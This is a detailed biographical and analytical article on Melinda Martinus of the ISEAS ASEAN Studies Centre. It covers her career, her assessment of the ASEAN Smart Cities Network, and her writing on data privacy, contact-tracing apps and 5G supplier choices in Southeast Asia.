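# Melinda Martinus: career and research at ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute

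## Education, earlier posts and role at ISEAS

Melinda Martinus trained as an urban planner and studies regional cooperation in Southeast Asia. She is a Fellow at the ASEAN Studies Centre of ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore, where she has worked since 2019. Most of her writing is policy commentary on what the region's governments have agreed to do together and how much of it they have done. Her subjects have included smart cities, digital infrastructure, the politics of ASEAN and climate policy.

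The mix of her research interests has shifted over time. Salzburg Global, an Austrian-based non-profit, lists smart cities, digitalisation, regional integration and climate among her interests in its profile *Melinda Martinus*, last updated in March 2025. The profile at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is evidently later, since it gives her present title. It mentions only sustainable development, climate governance and the policies that ASEAN countries would need for more ambitious climate targets.

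### ASEAN, ISEAS and the ASEAN Studies Centre

Five states founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 1967 as a bulwark against communism, as Glenn Ong and Tang Siew Mun recount in ASEANFocus' *ASEAN in Action* (2019), and it had ten members when Martinus joined the centre. It decides by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can hold up the rest. Ng Chee Khern, in The Straits Times' *What ASEAN can and cannot do for Singapore* (2026), argues that the founders made ASEAN loose on purpose, which explains both why it has lasted and why it achieves less than many people would like. The Lowy Institute's *Singapore's job as ASEAN chair* (October 2026) urges Singapore to use its 2027 chairmanship to settle who may act when members cannot reach consensus in time. Much of what Martinus writes about, including the ASEAN Smart Cities Network, depends on this kind of voluntary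 cooperation.

ASEAN divides its work into political-security, economic and socio-cultural "pillars". The socio-cultural pillar is the most varied and includes education and the environment. In ASEANFocus' *Taking Stock of ASEAN-ROK Relations* (2019), Nguyen Quoc Dzung, then Vietnam's deputy foreign minister, said his country's plans for chairing ASEAN included, under this pillar, training workers for the digital economy, providing social services for vulnerable groups, reducing deaths of mothers and newborns among ethnic minorities, and cooperating against fake news. A researcher on socio-cultural affairs can therefore write about many subjects. In September 2025, Martinus argued on Fulcrum, the ISEAS website for short commentary, that more student mobility within ASEAN would help the region integrate.

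ISEAS was founded in 1968 as the Institute of Southeast Asian Studies. It describes itself as an autonomous organisation and has three research programmes, which cover the region's economies, its societies and cultures, and its politics and strategy. It also has a separate ASEAN Studies Centre, which it launched on 21 July 2008 to do policy work on ASEAN, according to its 2009–10 annual report. A coordinator runs the centre, lead researchers each cover an area of ASEAN's work, and research officers support them. ISEAS publications carry a notice that authors alone are responsible for their facts and opinions, so an article by Martinus does not state the position of the institute or of Singapore.

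### Training and work in Indonesia

Martinus earned a bachelor's degree in urban planning at Tarumanagara University in Jakarta and a master's in the same field at Columbia University in New York. Salzburg Global lists both degrees and both universities but does not explicitly match them. The order comes from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's profile *Melinda Martinus*, which places Columbia "later". Neither profile dates the degrees.

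Before ISEAS, she worked in Indonesia as a researcher at Tarumanagara's Center for Metropolitan Studies, known as Centropolis, and as a programme manager at the Kota Kita Foundation. Both profiles list Kota Kita first. If they use the usual order, with the latest job first, she moved from the university to the foundation, but there are no dates to confirm this. Salzburg Global says she led research on governance, resilience, housing and slum improvement in Indonesian cities. That description names no specific projects or cities, and it is unclear whether the work was done only at Centropolis or for both employers.

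The two organisations approach cities differently. Centropolis belongs to the university's urban planning and real estate department, and its recent work concerns the growth of greater Jakarta. Suryadjaja, Widiastuti and Herlambang (2025), in *Rediscovering Large-Scale Real Estate Development With Small Neighbourhoods Centre's Yet So Irresistible*, trace two decades of that growth largely to big private estates such as BSD City, which developers planned with little room for the traditional structure of a community. Another Centropolis study, Suryadjaja and Herlambang's *JMA Urban Development in Post Capital City Relocation*, examines what happens to the metropolitan area once Indonesia moves its capital. Both studies postdate Martinus's time at Centropolis, so they indicate only what kind of place it is.

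Kota Kita ("our city" in Indonesian) is a non-profit in Surakarta, also called Solo, in Central Java. Its mission statement on the charity-giving platform Benevity, under *Yayasan Kota Kita Surakarta*, describes work in more than 22 Indonesian cities since 2010, from small street changes to city-wide assessments and strategic plans. *Kota Kita*, a profile by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), describes a team of 18 that informs residents, does research on the ground, and mediates between residents and city officials. Rights CoLab's *Kota Kita* adds that the organisation has built an online platform where residents can report safety needs and send repair requests directly to government agencies. The platform is a modest version of what smart-city programmes promise. Neither of Martinus's profiles connects her with it, but she came to the subject of smart cities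 from an employer that used technology as one of several ways to get residents heard.

### Posts at ISEAS

The centre's magazine, ASEANFocus, indicates that Martinus arrived between late August and late October 2019. In the issue of 20 August, the editors said goodbye to two colleagues, Termsak Chalermpalanupap and Moe Thuzar, and the masthead did not yet include Martinus. In the next issue, ASEANFocus' *Fuelling ASEAN's Energy Security* (2019), published on 25 October, they welcomed her as Lead Researcher (Socio-Cultural Affairs) and listed her on the editorial committee.

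Martinus almost certainly took over Moe Thuzar's post. Moe Thuzar signed a commentary for ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute (2018) as Lead Researcher (socio-cultural) in May 2018, and was still on the magazine's editorial committee in ASEANFocus (2019) at the end of June. The farewell in August and the welcome in October fit a handover, although the editors did not describe it as one. There is no account of how ISEAS recruited Martinus in either issue or in her profiles.

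Moe Thuzar's 2018 commentary was about the newly announced ASEAN Smart Cities Network. Less than three months after the welcome note, Martinus wrote about the same network in *China can boost Asean's smart-city dreams*, for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The network was already a subject for whoever held the socio-cultural post, and ISEAS may well have wanted a planner for that reason, so her training alone may not explain her interest in it.

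She was a Lead Researcher for at least five years. She has that title in a 12 January notice about that newspaper article from ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute (2020), in a 20 February notice from ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute (2024), and in her Salzburg Global profile of March 2025. By June 2026 her author page, Fulcrum's *Melinda Martinus*, listed her as a Fellow, so her title changed between those two months. Bylines on Fulcrum don't help date the change more closely, because the site puts an author's current title on old articles too. Undated profiles elsewhere are little better, since host organisations are often slow to update them.

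For part of this time she was affiliated with both the ASEAN Studies Centre and the ISEAS Climate Change in Southeast Asia Programme, according to the contributor note to Martinus, Qiu and Seah's *Cities and Climate Challenges in Southeast Asia*. Her co-author Sharon Seah coordinated both units, which must have made it easier for Martinus, an ASEAN researcher, to spend more of her time on climate.

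Martinus's move to Fellow was probably a promotion. Joanne Lin held the parallel post of Lead Researcher for security and political affairs in August 2022, when ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute (2022) listed her, Seah and Martinus together. By November 2026 Lin was a senior fellow and the centre's coordinator, according to her Business Times author page, *Joanne Lin and Aries A. Arugay*. Two careers are weak evidence that lead researchers are promoted to fellow posts, but both fit that pattern.

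ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's advertisement for a *Lead Researcher (Political & Security Affairs)*, the type of post Lin used to hold, gives a fair idea of a Lead Researcher's work. The post, open in February 2026, offered a two-year contract that could be extended. Applicants needed a postgraduate degree, at least seven years' relevant experience and citizenship of an ASEAN member state. The duties included research and policy papers, lectures, conferences, training courses for diplomats and civil servants, press interviews, and work on the annual State of Southeast Asia Survey. Martinus's own terms may have differed, and the seven-year requirement may not have applied in 2019. Still, these duties help to explain why she writes many short texts on current ASEAN affairs. She also co-edits two of the institute's annual surveys.

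### Where her work appears

ISEAS researchers publish policy papers, which have room for data and references, in the ISEAS Perspective series and short commentaries in Fulcrum. Some posts involve writing for both. One in the social and cultural programme, advertised by the institute as *Visiting Fellow / Fellow*, requires regular contributions to each.

Researchers often publish the same work more than once. They may write an ISEAS Perspective paper, shorten its argument into a commentary, and then have it published by the South China Morning Post, the Singapore broadcaster CNA, or ThinkChina, a Singapore-based magazine about China. Martinus published her work on 5G mobile networks as a paper for the institute and, in November 2020, as a newspaper article. In August 2022, Asialink, a centre at the University of Melbourne, republished a Fulcrum commentary she wrote with Seah and Lin.

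In 2021 Martinus and Seah wrote on Fulcrum that ASEAN countries had authorised US$730 billion in pandemic stimulus by 28 May, equal to 7.8% of the region's GDP, and that few had prioritised green spending. On 19 July the South China Morning Post ran an article on the same theme, which gave the region's GDP as US$9.34 trillion in its first sentence. Dividing US$730 billion by that figure gives 7.8%, so the two texts seem to use the same calculation. It is unclear whether the newspaper shortened the Fulcrum piece or Martinus reworked it.

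Reporters also draw on the commentaries. In May 2022 the German broadcaster DW quoted Martinus on the European Union's slowness to recognise ASEAN vaccine passports, in a story that referred to a Fulcrum commentary on tourism (ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, *Melinda Martinus quoted by DW*, 2022). All this extends her reach beyond Fulcrum's readership, but it also means that anyone who adds up her articles across outlets will count some arguments two or three times.

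Fulcrum's author page for Martinus listed 40 articles in April 2024 and 58 in June 2026, an increase of about one every six weeks. Many have co-authors, and the share may be growing. She was the sole author of three of the five articles at the top of the 2024 list, but of none of the top five in 2026. Five articles is a small sample, however, and she wrote the September 2025 piece on student mobility alone. The top five in 2026 include assessments of ASEAN summits and essays on the annual survey, written with colleagues such as Lin, Seah, Kristina Fong and Indira Zahra Aridati. For much of the recent work, it is hard to tell Martinus's ideas from the centre's.

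Her articles in the South China Morning Post show the change of subject more clearly. Her author feed there, *Melinda Martinus*, lists six pieces published between January 2020 and June 2025. The three from 2020 are about smart cities, greener cities after the Covid-19 lockdowns, and 5G. The later three are about green recovery spending, ASEAN's 2022 summits, and migrant workers as a link between Southeast Asia and the Gulf states.

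### Editing ASEANFocus

Martinus also helps to produce other people's writing. When she arrived, ASEANFocus was a printed magazine, published about every two months with support from the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation. The October 2019 issue, its thirtieth, covered subjects including the Rohingya crisis, nuclear power, gamelan music and the history of Singapore's presidential palace. Officials and outside academics wrote much of it, so the editors had many articles to commission and follow up on.

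Martinus began on the editorial committee. Hoang Thi Ha, then Lead Researcher for political and security affairs, was still production editor in December 2019, but Martinus held the post by March 2025. According to the 2026 advertisement, the production editor helps the managing editor coordinate content and deals with contributors, designers and the publisher.

By then the magazine had changed. Salzburg Global calls it biannual, and in late 2025 Fulcrum was running ASEANFocus as a category of online articles published individually. ASEANFocus+ is the centre's name for such short, timely pieces, and both the Lowy Institute and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describe Martinus as its production editor. She may not keep the whole task for long, because the February 2026 advertisement assigns the production editing of ASEANFocus to the new political-security researcher. Hoang Thi Ha held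 both roles in 2019.

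## Smart cities and city diplomacy

A smart city uses digital technology and data to run services and manage urban problems such as traffic, waste and flooding. City diplomacy, also called paradiplomacy, is cities' own dealings with foreign cities, governments and organisations. Martinus usually writes about the two together because her main case is the ASEAN Smart Cities Network, through which city governments seek foreign partners and money. She published a paper and a commentary on the network in April 2020. In a December 2025 chapter for a volume on city diplomacy from CIDOB (2025), a research centre in Barcelona, she assessed the network much more cautiously than she had in the commentary.

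### How the ASEAN Smart Cities Network works

Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, proposed the ASEAN Smart Cities Network in November 2017 (Tan, Taeihagh and Sha, *How Transboundary Learning Occurs*, 2021). ASEAN leaders established it in April 2018, while Singapore was chair.

Martinus (2025) describes a fairly simple procedure in *Singapore's Role in City Diplomacy*. Each member city writes a Smart City Action Plan, which sets out its priority projects and the results it wants in areas such as transport, energy and digital government. At annual meetings, city representatives present these plans to ASEAN governments and their "dialogue partners", outside countries such as Japan and South Korea that have formal ties with ASEAN. Investors, technology firms and development agencies can talk to the cities there and offer money, equipment or advice. At least on paper, the city decides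 how to design and carry out a project. The network also runs workshops and training.

The network does not fund projects or make rules, so nobody is committed to a plan until a partner signs up. In Johor Bahru, Malaysia, the regional development authority wanted a centre to collect and analyse planning data. The UN Development Programme paid for the framework documents and the US Trade and Development Agency paid for the technical design. In September 2024 the authority was still tendering for the system itself, according to the network's annual monitoring report (ASEAN, 2024). Work began that December, and the next annual report expected it to finish in 2026 (ASEAN, 2025). It is unclear how much the network helped find either donor.

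The network began with 26 cities. Martinus puts the number at 31, citing the 2024 monitoring report, but this was out of date when her chapter appeared, since ASEAN had counted 35 by the end of September 2025. According to ASEAN's page on the network, there were 38 by January 2026, when Dili in Timor-Leste joined.

### Singapore's motives

Martinus ascribes four motives to Singapore. The first is regional influence, which it gains by shaping what ASEAN's governments and cities work on. The second is economic competitiveness, since regional connections and the spread of new technology suit its knowledge-based economy. Third, Singapore wants to export its model of city government, which is centralised, led by technical experts and built around infrastructure. Martinus treats this as soft power, or influence through attraction rather than pressure. The fourth is a desire for coordinated responses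 to problems that cross borders, such as climate change.

She does not rank them, but the evidence is better for the self-interested ones. Tan and colleagues, whose study she cites, interviewed 19 officials, business people and researchers in seven countries between late 2019 and 2020. Their interviewees described the network as an extension of Singapore's soft power. One said that the Centre for Liveable Cities, a government think tank, also wanted to create a bigger regional market for Singaporean companies. By then public and private bodies in Singapore had formed more than 40 partnerships with member cities, in the form of memoranda and letters of intent. Eleven of the 19 interviewees were based in Singapore, so the study is a better guide to views of the network there than in Vientiane or Yangon.

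The evidence that the cities share cross-border problems is weaker. In its proposal, the concept note on ASEAN's website, Singapore cited the 90 million more people expected in the region's cities by 2030, as well as congestion, water and air quality, poverty and inequality. Most of these problems are common to the cities but do not cross borders. Cities can learn from each other about traffic, for example, without acting together, which is perhaps why a loose network seemed enough.

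Singapore also had an advantage that no other member could match. Martinez and Bunnell (2024) argue in *National sovereignty across city networks* that a world of states still constrains city governments, and that Singapore is an exception because it is both a city and a state. Martinus relies on this argument. In 2019 members chose Singapore for two more years as "Shepherd", an advisory and supporting role. Indonesia now has that role, and members re-elected it in September 2025, according to Hermawan in *Indonesia Re-Elected as ASCN Shepherd at the 8th ASCN Annual Meeting*. Indonesia plans to use its own aid money to train officials from Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar. The four motives therefore explain how the network started better than who runs it now.

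### Where the network breaks down

Martinus's first concern is that many member cities lack the budget powers, expertise and digital infrastructure to take part properly. She argues that well-resourced cities such as Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta attract more attention from outside partners and have more say over the agenda, while weaker ones risk becoming followers.

The number of projects per city does not support this. In ASEAN's 2025 lists, Siem Reap in Cambodia has eight, more than any other city, and Bangkok has two. But one of Bangkok's is a central railway station, while Siem Reap's include air quality sensors and a system for tracking internal documents. The lists give no costs, so Martinus could still be right about where the money goes.

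Central governments also constrain cities. Cities in Vietnam and Laos answer directly to the state. Indonesia and the Philippines have decentralised by law, but political fragmentation there weakens coordination. Because ASEAN reaches consensus among states, most city projects still need national approval. In Battambang, Cambodia, the national public works ministry even carries out the city's waste projects itself. In *Smart Cities Beyond Methodological Cityism*, Das, Woods and Kong argue from cases in Indonesia and Thailand that national development is critical to how people define and carry out smart city projects.

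This seems to conflict with another claim in Martinus's chapter, that the network lets ASEAN act faster than its usual procedures allow and occasionally bypass them. The claims can both be true if they apply to different activities, since officials can exchange advice without much permission but usually need it to build something.

The network also depends on outside donors. South Korea, Australia, the United States and Japan have helped to cover its running costs. Martinus calls this a pragmatic answer to a shortage of money. The donors' commitments can be large but short-term. Australia put AU$20 million into a smart cities trust fund that ran from April 2019 to June 2024, according to the *ASEAN Australia Smart Cities Trust Fund Mid-Term Review* from its foreign ministry, DFAT. More recently, Australia paid for a guide to financing smart city projects, and a Korean fund supported master's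 degrees for local officials at Seoul National University.

Martinus worries that donors bring competing interests. China, Japan and the United States court the same cities, and she cites a dispute over Huawei cameras in the Philippines. Maintenance is another, more ordinary risk. *Mushrooming Smart Cities in ASEAN Countries*, a report from ROLES at the University of Tokyo, argues that a city without a strong vision of its own may accept anything "smart" from anyone and then struggle to maintain it. Sihanoukville in Cambodia has had trouble maintaining its street cameras. The government installed 433 of them, and by 2025 several were damaged or stolen and a contractor was still helping the police run the system. Meanwhile, a national ministry was helping to buy 100 more cameras with AI. ASEAN names no foreign donor for the cameras, so maintenance problems are not limited to donated equipment.

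The last weakness is that the Singaporean model relies on a rich, centralised planning system, whereas many ASEAN cities have disputed land, poorly enforced building codes and large informal economies. Orlando Woods and Liyana Doneva reach much the same conclusion in an article for Singapore Management University, based on 290 interviews in seven places, including Jakarta. They found that many smart city projects never get past the pilot stage, and that Singapore's success depends on central coordination and strong public trust in government. They also describe an app for neighbourhood shopping malls that failed in Singapore because few shoppers used it or had heard of it. Some smart city projects fail because nobody needed them, and adapting Singapore's model to local conditions would not solve that problem.

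### Jakarta as an example

Jakarta, where Martinus earned one of her two planning degrees, has extensive informal settlements, and flooding harms its low-income residents most. Singapore's planners can combine data on population, transport and services to decide where a clinic for elderly people should go, then allocate the land. Planners in a city with informal settlements may have similar data but face unenforced rules and disputes over land ownership. Sensors can alert a riverside settlement to rising water, but they can't resolve whether the residents have a right to live there or where else they could afford to go.

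Martinus concludes that smart city projects in such places have to address equity, livelihoods and residents' participation as well as efficiency. Otherwise, she argues, digital government could deepen existing inequalities. Kong and Woods (2021), in *Scaling smartness, (de)provincialising the city*, had earlier named the gap between formal and informal parts of the city as one of three challenges likely to compromise the network, along with uneven infrastructure and poor integration between and within levels of government. Woods worked on both this paper and the interview project, so the two are not fully independent support for her argument.

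Jakarta's projects in the network fit her concern. ASEAN listed five in 2025: a support scheme for small businesses, the JakLingko transport system, the JAKI city app, a schools programme and a "living lab". The business scheme had 405,052 registrations between February 2020 and June 2025. Judging by their titles and categories, none of the five is mainly about flooding or housing.

The network does not exclude such work. Kuching and Seberang Perai in Malaysia list flood monitoring, Mandalay has built drains, and Nay Pyi Taw has built 3,000 low-cost homes. Jakarta's government could presumably have listed flood projects too, but it may seek help with flooding elsewhere. Martinus wrote in 2020 that C40, a separate network of large cities working on climate change, had helped Jakarta plan how to reduce the impact of floods. Jakarta's list is therefore weak evidence of how the city handles flooding,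 though it is better evidence of what the city uses this network for.

### What changed between 2020 and 2025

Martinus's ISEAS Perspective paper, *ASEAN Smart Cities Network: A Catalyst for Partnerships*, came out on 21 April 2020. In a commentary drawn from it and published the next day, Martinus (2020) judged that the network had succeeded in sharing knowledge among its members and in driving "desirable outcomes". Her examples were Chonburi in Thailand, which was working with Yokohama in Japan on an industrial smart city, and Banyuwangi in Indonesia, which the network had paired with the publisher John Wiley & Sons to develop e-learning and digital literacy.

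The network was only two years old, and these partnerships had no results yet to measure. ASEAN's 2025 entry for Chonburi is about hydrogen-powered forklifts and does not mention Yokohama. The entry for Banyuwangi describes digital training for about 75 young people a year and does not mention Wiley. The entries are short, so both partnerships may have continued without a mention.

In both 2020 and 2025, Martinus valued the network because it takes ASEAN's cooperation below the level of national governments and connects cities directly with partners. She has also consistently wanted cities to set their own priorities. In June 2020, she praised the network in *ASEAN Cities Putting the Smarts into the Fight Against Covid-19* (Martinus, 2020) for letting cities define programmes to suit local conditions instead of following standard guidelines. She still saw value in it in 2025, when she called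 it a prototype for a more distributed kind of ASEAN cooperation.

Her account of city autonomy changed most. In the April 2020 commentary she stressed that many central governments had handed power to local ones, but in the chapter she stresses how much power central governments have kept. She had also hoped that the network would help narrow the development gap between ASEAN members, and she now warns that it may reproduce that gap. Donors' rivalries, absent from the commentary, have become a major theme. She had already written about the funding itself in a 2020 paper, which she cites. Overall, she warns in 2025 that the network could become "a showcase platform rather than a driver of structural transformation".

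Other researchers were already describing many of these obstacles in 2020. A week after her commentary, *ASEAN Smart Cities* (2020), a commentary from the Singapore think tank RSIS, argued that geopolitical tension over technologies such as 5G had overshadowed the network's goals. Tan and colleagues, who conducted interviews around the same time, found complicated governance, limited capacity and a lack of political will and resources.

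### Is it a showcase?

The monitoring reports give some support to the warning. The number of projects rose from 108 in September 2024 to 134 a year later, and the number completed rose from 11 to 18, or from about 10% to 13% of the total. Four of the 18 completed projects appear from their titles to be plans, strategies or roadmaps. Six of the 18 are in Singapore and Brunei, ASEAN's two richest members, and none is in the Philippines, Thailand or Vietnam. Most of the unfinished projects are classed as "ongoing", a broad category that also includes efforts to expand existing work.

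Some services have reached users despite the low completion rate. Manila's city services app had 1.2 million registered users by May 2024, and 6,973 patients used Makassar's home healthcare service that year. The reports do not show how much the network contributed, since cities and national governments run these services and might have done so without it.

Woods and Doneva consider Banyuwangi's Smart Kampung programme a success because each village designs its own digital services, and residents who struggle with apps can use kiosks in village offices. That supports Martinus's argument for local adaptation, but this too is a local achievement and is little evidence of the value of a regional network.

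Tan and colleagues found that the network's members mostly share ideas, and recommended that they move on to sharing policy tools. If that is still true, Martinus was broadly right both times, because a network can spread knowledge well and still change little in practice.

ASEAN has since tried to address some of these weaknesses through an action plan for 2026–2035, which the network adopted under Malaysia's chairmanship. Its pillars include strong institutions and innovation beyond capital cities, according to WargaBiz's *ASCN8 KPKT kickstarts regional dialogues to build smarter future* (2025), a Malaysian news item. Both match what Martinus thinks the network needs to avoid becoming a showcase. But Mohd Hazli bin Ahmad, the Malaysian official who chaired the September 2025 meeting, said the plan's success would depend on each member state's resolve to implement it (ASEAN, 2025). Cities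 are already slowed down by needing approval from their national governments.

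## Data privacy, 5G and artificial intelligence

Martinus wrote most of her work on digital technology in 2020 and early 2021, when Southeast Asian governments were introducing contact-tracing apps and telecoms companies were choosing suppliers for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. She wrote mainly about personal data and 5G equipment suppliers, and mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) only in passing.

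### Smart technology in the pandemic

In June 2020, Martinus gave examples in Fulcrum's *ASEAN Cities* of technology that was helping people through the first lockdowns. Telkom Indonesia, the state telecoms company, and four start-ups had built a website where people could follow case numbers and report shortages of medical equipment. Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and delivery company, had added 100,000 small businesses to its services by 4 June. In Bangkok, about 22 medical start-ups were giving remote consultations through a shared platform. A businessman in Ho Chi Minh City was giving rice to people who had lost their jobs, using a dispensing machine with a camera so that they did not have to crowd together.

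Martinus drew three lessons: developers should keep revising their products, governments should work with companies and communities, and programmes should suit the place where people use them. Her examples were only months old, and the commentary has almost no evidence of results beyond Gojek's sign-ups. She mentioned privacy once, crediting the developers of TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing app, with continually modifying it in response to feedback, partly to protect users' data. In January 2021 the Singapore government disclosed that police had used that data in a murder investigation.

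### Three kinds of privacy risk

Martinus was much warier in a 2022 book chapter published by Springer. She relied on academic papers, official statements and press reports, and collected no new data. Many of the web sources were accessed on 5 April 2021, so her account probably stops around then. The chapter is a useful record of people's worries, but without interviews or technical tests it can't show which were justified.

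She divides the risks of smart cities into data breaches, cyberattacks and surveillance, and gives a Southeast Asian case for each.

Martinus's example of a data breach is MyKad, the identity card that Malaysia launched in 2001 with a budget of RM276 million (about US$67 million). Its chip holds a photograph and a thumbprint scan, and the government intended it to combine national identity, driving licence, passport application and health information. Several agencies could read and write data on the card. Following a legal paper from 2004, Martinus objects that officials granted access without public disclosure and that the registration laws did not specify which information was off limits. She calls this a landmark breach but describes no leak. Her evidence concerns weak limits on authorised access, which can harm people's privacy even if no one hacks the system.

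The second case, Tokopedia, did involve a leak. Users of this Indonesian shopping platform, who could also pay electricity and water bills there, gave it identity documents and bank details. In May 2020 the company confirmed an attack aimed at the data of 15 million users. It said passwords were still protected and no payment information had leaked. Experts replied that criminals could use phone numbers and email addresses for spam and phishing. A cybersecurity research group blamed the number of employees with access to internal systems, and Martinus adds that such platforms depend on many outside companies. Her first two categories overlap here, since a cyberattack can cause a data breach.

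The surveillance case is the Safe Philippines project, a plan for 12,000 cameras and facial-recognition technology in Manila and Davao. Officials said it would reduce crime and attract investment. Opposition grew after President Rodrigo Duterte and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that Chinese companies would take part. Martinus writes that it was unclear which company would supply the equipment, though Huawei was the likely candidate. *Cybersecurity and geopolitics*, a commentary on The Strategist, an Australian think tank's website, instead describes a US$383 million deal with China Telecom and Huawei.

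Critics feared that the Chinese government could exploit Huawei's equipment, and China and the Philippines also had a long-running maritime dispute. One Philippine senator wanted to exclude Chinese vendors altogether. Martinus reached a narrower conclusion, that governments need standard guidelines for choosing suppliers and should hold suppliers to ethical procedures. These guidelines would help governments decide who provides the cameras, but not whether police should use facial recognition in public places at all. She raises the second question, citing an argument that surveillance systems let governments draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

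### Three contact-tracing apps

The second half of the chapter compares contact-tracing apps in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. In Bluetooth tracing, nearby phones exchange signals. The app estimates distance from signal strength and records how long the contact lasts, so that health officials can warn people who have been near an infected person. Tracing works well only if most people take part, and Martinus puts the threshold at about three-quarters of the population.

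| App | Personal data | Law at the time | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether (Singapore) | Phone number, identification details, user ID and Bluetooth contacts, with a 25-day limit for contact data on the device | Infectious Diseases Act, then a 2021 law on police access | Police used data that the government had promised to use only against Covid-19 |
| MySejahtera (Malaysia) | Name, identity card, phone number, email, home address, age, gender and ethnicity | Personal Data Protection Act 2010, which does not bind the government | Little explanation of who built the app or how it handled data |
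| PeduliLindungi (Indonesia) | Name, phone number, location and Wi-Fi hardware address, plus access to photos and files | Two decrees, but no comprehensive privacy law | It collected far more data than contact tracing needs |

TraceTogether began in March 2020 as a voluntary app. By June it had 1.8 million downloads, which Martinus describes as less than a quarter of the population, but which was closer to a third of Singapore's roughly 5.7 million people. She may have misread the newspaper report she cites, whose headline gives 25% as the share of *users* who had updated the app. Either way, uptake was well below what tracing needed. The minister in charge attributed this to technical difficulties with the app on iPhones, while critics pointed out that many poor and elderly people had no smartphone.

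The government responded with a wearable token, and nearly 40,000 people signed a petition objecting to round-the-clock surveillance. Officials replied that the token had no GPS or internet connection and could not reveal anyone's location. They later made the app or token compulsory at places such as cinemas, schools and workplaces.

Martinus regards TraceTogether as the least intrusive of the three apps, and she is probably right about its design. But the design did not prevent the data from being used for other purposes. The police already had general powers to demand data for an investigation, and a ministerial promise could not override those powers. After a public outcry, parliament restricted police use to serious crimes. Singapore shut TraceTogether down in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, apart from the records in the murder case.

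Besides tracing contacts, MySejahtera let Malaysians assess their own symptoms, check in at premises with a QR code and register for vaccination. Several states also had their own check-in apps. When daily cases reached four figures in early 2021, many people reported an infection and heard nothing back. More data would not have solved this, because there were too few health workers to follow up.

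Martinus found no clear information on whether an outside company had developed the MySejahtera app. In 2022 it emerged that a private company, KPISoft, had built it without a formal contract. The app remained in use after the pandemic as a general health service.

In Indonesia, human rights groups wrote to the communications minister to demand a clear privacy policy for the contact-tracing app PeduliLindungi and the release of its source code. Martinus relies most on a report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the app collected users' locations, could read their photos and files, and sent data to a server belonging to Telkom Indonesia. None of this was necessary for Bluetooth tracing. Martinus treats Telkom as a third party that adds to the risk of a breach, although in her June 2020 commentary she presented the company as an example of helpful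 innovation. In March 2023 the health ministry replaced PeduliLindungi with a broader health app, SatuSehat.

### Her recommendations and later privacy laws

Martinus first asks lawmakers to state how far privacy law overrides other laws. Singapore's experience is the best argument for this, and its 2021 restriction on police use of contact-tracing data is the kind of rule she wanted. But the restriction covered only that data, and Singapore's main privacy law still does not apply to public agencies, which follow separate rules.

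Her second recommendation is to punish everyone responsible for a breach and, if possible, to limit how many parties handle the data. When she wrote, Indonesia's penalties stopped at measures such as warnings and temporary suspensions, but Law No. 27 of 2022 on personal data protection has prison terms for some offences and covers public bodies as well as companies. Enforcement has been slower. The government had not yet set up the agency meant to supervise it when the law's two-year transition period ended in October 2024.

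Malaysia amended its data protection law in 2024. Companies must now report data breaches, the maximum fine for breaking the law's main principles rose from RM300,000 to RM1 million, and contractors that process data have their own security duties. But the law still exempts the federal and state governments, so the gap Martinus identified in the case of MySejahtera remains.

She also recommends "layering" data protection. Regulators would require service providers to divide data processing into several components, which should make it easier to stop an attack before it reaches every component. She does not specify the components or who should run them. If a different contractor ran each one, this would conflict with her advice to limit the number of parties involved. The two recommendations are more compatible if one organisation keeps separate systems with separate access rights.

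### 5G and the choice of suppliers

*The intricacies of 5G development in Southeast Asia* (Martinus, 2020), published on 13 November, dealt with a similar problem in mobile networks. 5G offers faster connections with less delay, which makes it useful for driverless cars and the connected sensors of a smart city, but it also makes a country dependent on the network's supplier. The first Trump administration was restricting Chinese digital technology on security grounds, and Southeast Asian companies had to decide how much of it to buy.

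In the newspaper version, *Huawei and 5G* in the South China Morning Post, Martinus wrote that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE still dominated the market, but Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland were gaining ground. Singtel, Singapore's largest operator, had chosen Ericsson, while M1 and StarHub had chosen Nokia. Malaysia's Axiata planned to use two vendors, and Globe Telecom in the Philippines wanted to buy one-fifth of its 5G equipment from companies other than Huawei.

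Singapore's communications minister said the government had not specifically excluded any vendor. A smaller contract supports this, as TPG Telecom was to work with Huawei on localised networks (Jayakumar and Harjani, 2020, *5G and Techno-Nationalism*). In April 2020, RSIS (2020) described Vietnam as the only ASEAN member to have shut Huawei out of its national networks, although the Vietnamese company Viettel was willing to work with Huawei through its subsidiaries abroad, including in Cambodia.

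Stated preferences for 5G suppliers were a poor guide to purchases. In an ISEAS survey of more than 1,300 experts, analysts and business leaders, which the journalist Dewey Sim reported on, 39% preferred Samsung as a 5G developer, a quarter had confidence in Chinese companies and 13% chose American ones. Yet Martinus found that Samsung had no significant presence in the region's 5G infrastructure. Most respondents did not have to buy the equipment or make it work with an existing network. Huawei's low prices, which she mentions in the privacy chapter, matter more to those who do.

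Martinus wanted ASEAN to explore common compliance standards for digital technology and ways to spread risk across suppliers. She also wanted members to keep their markets open, fair and competitive. Common standards would let governments judge every company by the same test instead of by its nationality. A country with several suppliers could cope better if sanctions or a security flaw affected one of them. She later gave much the same answer to the camera dispute.

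The proposal has two difficulties. Technical tests can find flaws in equipment but can't show what a supplier's home government might later demand of the company, which was the main fear about Huawei. ASEAN would also have to agree on the standards by consensus, and its members initially held very different positions on Huawei. *Indo-Pacific 5G survey*, by the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, placed countries on a range from "No way, Huawei" to "Huawei Strong". Diversifying suppliers was easier because each operator could do it alone.

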